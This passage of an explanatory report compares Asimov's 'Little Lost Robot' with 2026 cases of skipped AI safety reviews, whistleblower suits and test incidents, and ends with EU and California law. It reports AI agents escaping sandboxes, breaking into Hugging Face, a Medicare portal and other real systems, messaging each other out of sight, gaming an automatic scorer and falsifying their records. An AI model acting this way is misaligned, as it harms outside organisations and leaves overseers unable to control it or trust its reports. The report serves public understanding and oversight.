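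Microsoft changed its account of the tests in India. In June 2024 its spokesman told the *New York Times* that the tests had not used any OpenAI model. After the newspaper published this, he confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He also said that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode in May 2026 when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the TechCrunch report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted the company to have safety processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she also said that in her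 "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

Anyone who used Bing in India could have noticed the test. In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that people had complained about the chatbot the previous November. The problems resembled those that led Microsoft to limit conversations to five turns after the public launch. But a user who got a strange answer could not have known that a safety board should have reviewed the model first. The public learned of the test after about three months and of the missing approval after about a year and a half.

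Microsoft launched the chatbot three months after the complaints in India. It had a commercial reason to hurry, though nobody has shown that this is why it skipped the review. The board could examine what the two companies submitted, but it evidently couldn't stop a company from launching a product without asking.

In the same lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

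If Murati is right, the review could be skipped without anyone changing the model or the rule, because a senior manager who thinks the lawyers have granted an exception has no reason to insist on a review. Her statement carries some weight because she risked a perjury charge if she lied. But she was describing a conversation with Altman, whose job she briefly took over in 2023, and she now runs another AI company. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that a jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026. That suit was about whether OpenAI had strayed from its original mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati.

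### Unauthorised changes to Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on the social network X. With every question, it also receives a set of standing instructions called a system prompt. The prompt is ordinary text, so anyone with the right access can change Grok's behaviour in minutes without retraining it.

xAI has twice said that an employee did this without permission. In February 2025, users spotted an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that the company had removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt in the early hours of 14 May so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic, and that this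 broke the company's internal policies. It promised to publish the prompts, prevent employees from changing them without a review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

These statements are admissions, but they are also convenient for xAI, because an employee acting alone is a less damaging explanation than an order from above. The company did not publicly name the person responsible for the May change, so outsiders can't check the story. Even by xAI's account, one person could change the answers a widely used chatbot gave the public, and the company's review process failed to stop the change.

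If xAI's account is correct, the employee deceived the company, whereas at Hyper Base the company helped to deceive everyone else. Somebody also added an order that took priority over Grok's ordinary job of answering the question, which is closer to the classified directive in *RoboCop* than to the deleted limit in "Little Lost Robot".

xAI did not blame a rogue employee for Grok's worst episode. In July 2025 the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and blamed "deprecated code" and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express. If that explanation is right, this was an accident and not a covert deployment, although an accident of this sort still raises the question of how the company had tested the update.

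In all three episodes the public noticed quickly because Grok's answers were there for anyone to read.

### Three former employees who sued

Devin Kim, Robert Gruendel and Javier Medrano each say a company dismissed them after they objected to weak safety practices. Both they and the companies have a financial stake in whose account is believed, and a court complaint presents only one side. But someone who worked on the machine can describe things that no outsider would have seen, and some of these claims are specific enough for a court to check.

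Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its first engineers and later led work on tools for training its models. He sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. In his complaint, Kim says he warned repeatedly that releasing Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. He says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present his safety findings to the leadership.

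One claim in the complaint comes close to covert deployment. Kim alleges that as xAI prepared to release its programming model Grok Code 1, Ba tried to get around European Union safety rules by misrepresenting metrics to avoid a legally required audit. Financial Express quotes the complaint as saying that Ba preferred releasing an unsafe model to releasing a poor-performing one, and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene".

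This would avoid detection more effectively than deceiving an auditor, because no auditor would come. In the inspection game, it would reduce the chance of an inspection to zero before the overseer made any choice. However, the complaint describes only an attempt, and the European authorities were never misled if Musk stepped in before the figures reached them. The complaint also says that Musk had told the company to set up safety testing and that Ba ignored him, so the accusation is mainly against one manager.

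Claims Journal reported that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) gives the same account of the dismissal, but both reports rely on Kim's complaint, so Bloomberg's doesn't corroborate the account. Ba left xAI in February 2026. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks.

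Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash a quarter of an inch (about six millimetres) deep into a steel refrigerator door.

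Figure had asked Gruendel to prepare a safety plan to show to two possible investors. Gruendel says he told the executives not to weaken it afterwards, but that they "gutted" it in the same month that the company completed a large funding round. He believes this could have misled the investors and might count as fraud. Figure dismissed him in September 2025, and he says it gave only a vague explanation about a change in business direction. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

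A safety plan is a promise about future limits, so abandoning one doesn't by itself change a robot. Although the investors may have relied on the plan, nobody had made them responsible for checking the robots' safety. Of the four acts, this is closest to misreporting, and only if the company let the investors keep believing in a plan it had dropped. Figure's reply doesn't contradict all of Gruendel's account, because a company could have good reasons to dismiss an employee whose warnings about its robots were correct.

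Medrano managed road tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in Houston in 2024. In these tests, a driver sits in the car and takes over when the software makes a mistake, and a manager supports the drivers. According to SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, Medrano says Tesla's safety protocol allowed 15 drivers per manager, but he ended up as the only manager for 38 vehicles running around the clock in three shifts.

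He says he worked up to 80 hours a week and gave unsafe guidance because he had slept so little. In the complaint, he blames understaffing for a collision. After a second one, he told the personnel department that he couldn't remember his call with the driver involved and believed he had taken it in his sleep. Tesla gave his job to one of his subordinates in April 2025 and dismissed him the next month. He says it also moved two team leaders from Dallas to help his successor. If it did, that suggests Tesla accepted that the job was too big for one person, though it could have been reorganising for another reason.

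Medrano also claims that Tesla trained the drivers to wait until the last possible moment before intervening, so that the company could gather data. Some delay is arguably reasonable, because a driver who takes over too early never finds out whether the software would have handled the situation. But a late intervention leaves little room for error, which makes good supervision more important.

BGR's *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* describes the suit as a federal whistleblower case. Campbell (2026) covered it for Engadget in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, and Engadget asked Tesla for comment. The case is at an early stage, and the court has scheduled the first pretrial conference for 19 November 2026.

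By Medrano's account, Tesla switched off a safety rule that was in use. It is less clear that the company hid this from anyone, since he says he complained to it repeatedly. The staffing limit was also Tesla's own, so exceeding it was covert only if the company had told a regulator, or anyone else responsible for checking the tests, that it kept to the limit.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with a programming model on 5 February, announced the first launch that the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework forbids releasing such a model without safeguards, and that OpenAI listed several, including safety training, automated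 monitoring and restricted access to advanced features.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

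OpenAI's defence had two steps:

1. The framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work independently for long periods.
2. GPT-5.3-Codex did not show long-range autonomy in the company's tests, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

Critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the documents and did not find the requirement ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less capable model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

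The first step seems weaker to an outsider. When a company writes a rule, finds it ambiguous and chooses the reading that lets it release a product, the rule hasn't restrained the company much. The company could have clarified the wording before it had a model ready to release. The second step is a technical judgment that might well be correct, but the people who made it worked for the company or advised it.

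The Solarians in *Robots and Empire* also narrowed what a rule covered without changing its text. OpenAI, however, put its interpretation in the safety report, where the Midas Project could read it and object within days. So even if OpenAI broke its own rule, the release was not covert. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

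California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different matter. The case centres on an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case may therefore never resolve the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex.

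Part of the complaint concerns misreporting. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Missing the signs would be a mistake, but ignoring them while continuing to give those assurances would be concealment.

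Internal documents could help settle which it was. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI employees had written emails expressing concern that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. If such warnings reached the people responsible for the assurances, it would be harder to argue that OpenAI had simply missed the problem. But employees at large companies put many concerns in writing, and a court would need to see how specific these warnings were and what the company did about them.

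CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation, which he opened in September. The complaint says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. The state claims that the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during tests but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

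OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. But a company that writes its own report chooses which questions to answer, so OpenAI could have published reports and still withheld answers.

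Bonta objected to comparisons with fiction. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as saying that the attack had evoked "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", but was the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. "Little Lost Robot" would support his argument fairly well, since Asimov also traces a robot's disappearance to decisions by a government and a company. Bonta still has to prove that OpenAI's culture caused the attack.

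### Open bargaining over rules

Governments also ask AI companies for less restricted versions of their models, sometimes openly. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its model Claude for US national-security agencies that would refuse less often when working with classified information. An analyst whose job is to read secret documents has little use for a model trained to be wary of them, just as Hyper Base had little use for a robot that dragged people out of harmless radiation.

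Anthropic announced that these models existed and described broadly how they differed. This is more than the public in Asimov's story learned, but it isn't full disclosure. Outsiders can't test a model that runs on classified systems, so they have to trust what the company and the agencies say about the scope of the exception.

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department had a dispute over another kind of limit, restrictions on how customers may use its model. The department wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* (2026) says that Anthropic balked at letting the government use its technology to power autonomous weapons and help with mass surveillance. At the end of February, OpenAI made a deal with the department to replace Anthropic. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's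 position a few days earlier.

The case closely resembles the bargain at Hyper Base in several ways. In both, a military customer found a developer's restriction inconvenient and had money and power to use against it. In Asimov's story, the government threatened U.S. Robots with antirobot legislation, while the Defense Department threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could have cost the company business with other government contractors. Each customer was also part of a government that could have regulated the developer.

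But U.S. Robots agreed to the change and hid it, while Anthropic refused and the argument took place in public, which General Kallner had wanted to avoid. Legislators, journalists and employees could take sides before anything had gone wrong.

Openness did not guarantee that the restriction would survive. No rival manufacturer appears in "Little Lost Robot", so a refusal by U.S. Robots might have left the base with ordinary robots. The Pentagon, however, had another supplier ready. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race includes this competitive pressure. A customer in the AI industry may not need anyone to weaken a rule secretly if it can openly buy from a company with a different rule.

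### Where the cases depart from Asimov's plot

Several people in these cases are counterparts to Susan Calvin. Kim and Gruendel both say their superiors treated safety work as an obstacle, and Murati says her chief executive gave her false information about a review. Calvin faced prison if she went public, but Kim, Gruendel and Medrano went public and could seek compensation in court under whistleblower protection laws.

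The motives are also similar, and all came from ordinary business pressures. U.S. Robots wanted a government contract, Figure was raising money, xAI was about to release a product, and Tesla, if Medrano is right, was saving money on managers. The people accused could have acted on these pressures without wanting to harm anyone.

Loss of control is much harder to find in these cases. Asimov's Nestor 10 disappeared because of its altered First Law and a careless order, but nobody claims that the missing review in India, the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex or the figures for Grok Code 1 left an operator unable to stop its machine. Grok's behavior embarrassed xAI, but the company could rewrite the prompt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closest to Nestor 10, but the state alleges that OpenAI had too few safeguards around them, not that it secretly removed one.

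In Asimov's story, only a general, a few company officials and a small staff on an asteroid had to keep the secret. A secret is harder to keep at a large AI company, where hundreds or thousands of people work and often change jobs. Even so, Microsoft's missing approval took a year and a half to become public.

### Employees who use AI against the rules

Lawsuits are weak evidence of how often people put AI to work without permission. A survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG gives some idea of how common the most everyday version is, in which an employee uses a chatbot in a way the employer has forbidden. The survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, almost half said they had used it in ways that went against their organisation's policies or guidelines, and more than half said they had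 hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own.

The sample is large and covers many industries. Respondents reported their own behavior, which is more direct than the German studies of machine guards, where people estimated what others did. People tend to understate their own rule-breaking, so the true share could be higher. But the question doesn't separate serious violations from trivial ones. An employee who pastes a confidential customer list into a free chatbot and one who uses an unapproved tool to tidy up an email could both answer yes. Some respondents will also have been unsure what the policy was.

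These employees usually haven't altered the chatbot, which works as its developer intended, but their employer hasn't approved its use. Still, like the factory workers who bypass guards, they save time immediately, while the possible harm is distant or falls on someone else. In both settings, at least a large minority seem to find this trade-off worthwhile.

The survey can't be used to estimate how often AI companies hide altered models from regulators. An employee can decide alone, in a few seconds, to use a forbidden chatbot, while hiding a model usually requires several people to cooperate and exposes the company to much larger penalties. No comparable survey has asked a representative sample of AI developers' staff whether their company has skipped a required safety review.

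### How much depends on insiders

Insiders supplied the central claim in five of the eight cases in the table. Without them, the public would probably not know about the missing review in India, Murati's conversation with Altman, the figures for Grok Code 1, Figure's safety plan or the workload of Tesla's manager in Houston.

Outsiders found the other three cases from evidence they could already see. Grok posted its answers in public. OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report, so the Midas Project could compare the two. Hugging Face, a separate company, could see the attack on its own systems. None of these methods would work for a model that a company uses internally, under unpublished rules, and that harms no one outside the company.

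Insiders often speak out late. Gruendel sued about two months after his dismissal, Kim about nine months after his and Medrano about fourteen, and each had worked with the alleged problem for some time before being dismissed. Such lawsuits are also a poor sample of cases, because only someone who has lost a job and has a legal claim can bring one. They leave out employees who object and persuade the company to restore a safeguard, which makes companies look worse than they are. They also leave out employees who lose the argument, say nothing more and keep their jobs, and this omission makes companies look better than they are.

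Relying on insiders may also become less effective as companies give more of their work to AI systems, because the models that Köbis and colleagues tested refused dishonest requests much less often than people did.

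## AI systems that left their limits during tests in 2026

During 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems while developers or outside firms were training or testing the models. These incidents are relevant to the second half of Asimov's pattern because in each case people had relaxed or misjudged a model's limits and lost control of it, and in some cases they took months to tell anyone. The incidents are not covert deployment, since there is no evidence that any operator planned them.

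Most of the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. In these tests, developers switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and actions, to find out what a model could do for a criminal who got past its safeguards. They usually rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the model from reaching outside systems.

| Incident | Limits that were off, missing or faulty | What the AI reached | Who noticed first |
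|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Classifiers off; sandbox had flaws | Production servers and private code | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agent and Medicare | Some product safeguards missing | Internal files, credentials and statistics | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Classifiers and monitoring off; internet on by mistake | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini | Internet on by mistake | Systems of three companies | Google or its testing firm |
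| UK AI Security Institute | Classifiers off for OpenAI's model; internet on deliberately | Real people and organisations, but no attack succeeded | The institute |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the attack back to May. OpenAI had asked an agent, a model that works through a task using software tools, to complete a spreadsheet from files it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software to agents. Within days, other agents were leaving one another messages on that server.

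OpenAI had several chances to stop what followed:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about.
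- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. Agents found another way onto the internet the next day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how much the messages between agents mattered. OpenAI trained its research model while agents could use the message board and the internet, so the model may have learned from an unfixed fault.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used this model, and the company never intended to release it.

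Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents.

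Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact non-public information from their report. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. That account is probably true, since it embarrasses the company, but it may be incomplete.

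OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were attacking its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

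### The Medicare portal

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation of the Australian incident. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the answer in published statistics, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

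The break-in took place early on 19 June Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing old training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. In the same review, OpenAI found activity at three other Australian agencies, although at one of them the model apparently downloaded only public material.

Emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline:

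1. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
2. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. It wrote to an address where members of the public can report security problems, and the agency didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours.
3. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.
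4. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public on 24 September, 14 days after the email.

OpenAI was responsible for most, but not all, of this delay. The messages also show that government staff worried the company might announce the breach before they were ready.

OpenAI's first email was also wrong on an important point. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in the meantime, but an agency that relied on the email might have left the exposed credentials in use. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

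### Tests that were online by mistake

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude had broken into real systems. All six used test environments from Irregular, an outside firm. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online.

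Three versions of Claude were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of real data. In all four of these runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.
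- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its report, and neither had noticed the break-ins. They might never have been discovered if Anthropic hadn't checked its records.

Google's incident had a similar cause. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular had given a fictional company a name that overlapped with a real internet domain, and had unintentionally left some test environments online. In May, Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. Google says Gemini stopped once it determined the companies were real, and that it caused no damage. Unlike Anthropic, Google has not given a detailed public account of what the model did before it stopped, so these claims are hard to check.

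### A government body's own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in late July. AISI reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to win approval for it. None of the attempts succeeded.

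The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI explains that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. AISI, whose job is to check other organisations' models, was the operator in this test, and it accepts that its omission may have contributed to the incident.

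The institute counted 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, while Anthropic counted six in 141,006, or roughly one in 23,500. These rates aren't directly comparable as measures of carelessness, because the institute included failed attempts and deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins among all the runs in which Claude could have got online.

### How long disclosure took

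Anthropic and Google have given only months for some dates, so some of the lags are ranges. Anthropic's range is for its earliest incident.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered by developer or tester | Made public | Lag from event | Lag from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 days, or 10 to OpenAI's disclosure | 1 day |
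| Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September, by the prime minister | 97 days | At least 43 days |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | 91–120 days | 6 days |
| Google | May | July | 18 September, by the press | 110–140 days | 49–79 days |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August, by AISI | 10 days | 7 days |

In three of the five cases, the public first learned of the incident from someone other than the developer. Hugging Face revealed the break-in at its own company before it knew who was behind it. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that Albanese disclosed the Medicare incident days before OpenAI apologised. Google confirmed its incident only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login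 credentials during test*.

The time from an incident to its disclosure mostly reflects how well an organisation monitors its own tests, while the time from discovery to disclosure also depends on how willing it is to disclose what it found. Anthropic did badly on the first measure and fairly well on the second. It didn't notice its earliest break-in for about three months or more, but it notified the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents and published an account three days later.

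Google waited at least seven weeks after learning that Gemini had hacked three companies before it disclosed this publicly. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular told the AI companies about the problems in late July and that Google informed the three businesses. Other developers were publishing similar incidents that summer, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a lapse. This weakens any argument Google could make that nobody else needed to know about a harmless mistake. It is unclear whether the company would have said anything without the newspaper's report.

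The reviews that found the older incidents depended on accurate records of what the models had done. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues evaluated agents' records and found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The falsifications were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. Still, a company that searches such records for old incidents could miss some.

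### Asimov's outcome or a containment error?

General Kallner, who weakened the First Law, and the testers, who switched off their classifiers, both had sensible reasons. On one reading, the incidents of 2026 therefore repeat the outcome of Asimov's story without the secrecy. One of the three investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence.

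The developers' explanations support this reading. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. The classifiers mainly exist to stop people from misusing a model, which is the function the testers wanted to suspend, but they can also stop a model from attacking somebody on its own initiative. Suspending them had the same kind of side effect as removing the inaction clause at Hyper Base.

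The other reading is that these were containment errors, which the tests revealed before the models could do anything worse. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the problem lay more in the set-up than in the model's aims. Its argument is reasonable, though limited. Claude was assigned to attack a target and told that nothing around it was real, and a correctly configured machine would have kept it offline. Google's incident also fits this description.

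But a faulty set-up doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, or why hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that they knew was out of bounds. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) accepts that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This does not necessarily mean that the agents had a larger aim of their own. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nestor 10 also caused most of its trouble by following an order too thoroughly.

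This second reading also overstates how well the testing worked. AISI found its own incident within days and contained it within about an hour of discovery, which is roughly how a test should work. But Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI found the older break-ins only because that attack led them to search their records. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the attack, but the staff on call let the test continue.

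Encouragingly, Anthropic's newest model stopped on its own, as Gemini reportedly did. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, because its three incidents were not a controlled comparison and even the newest model went further than the company would have liked.

Neither reading fits the Medicare incident well. Nobody had asked the model to hack anything, so the need to measure its hacking ability can't explain what it did. It was asked to look up public statistics, and OpenAI says it sets such tasks because they resemble what users might ask. A company could easily give the same kind of work to an unreleased model in internal deployment, where there may be no test to review afterwards.

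## What the law lets authorities see

Most of the AI incidents of 2026 were discovered because a victim noticed a break-in or a developer searched its own records. For an authority to find out sooner, a law has to require the developer to report the problem or allow someone else to look for it. Several new laws do some of this, but what they cover depends heavily on their definitions. A rule that seems to cover every powerful model may not apply to one that its developer uses only internally.

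Many of the rules are also new. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 bind the largest AI developers. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU's new machinery rules apply from 20 January.

### Europe: the power to test a model

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

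These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate models itself or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

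No US state law described below expressly gives a public authority this kind of power to test a model. But the Commission can ask for a model only if it knows the model exists, and it depends on the developer to hand over the right one. The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not expressly provide for unannounced visits.

The rules apply to models that a developer places on the EU market. According to the Act's preamble, they should not apply to a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes, isn't essential for providing a product or service to others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A research model that never leaves the company could fit this description, but a model that checks a public chatbot's answers probably would not. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

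### California: reports without inspections

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model when they deploy it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public disclosure with the EU's approach, where developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators.

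Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a model internally for years without publishing a report on it. The developer must still explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

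The summaries sent to the office therefore cover only the assessments that a developer carries out. A developer that never assesses a particular model has nothing to summarise for it. This may break the developer's own framework, but the office has no separate list of internal models that would reveal the missing assessment. Outsiders can't compare the summaries with what they know either, because the summaries are confidential.

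A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

- somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
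- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

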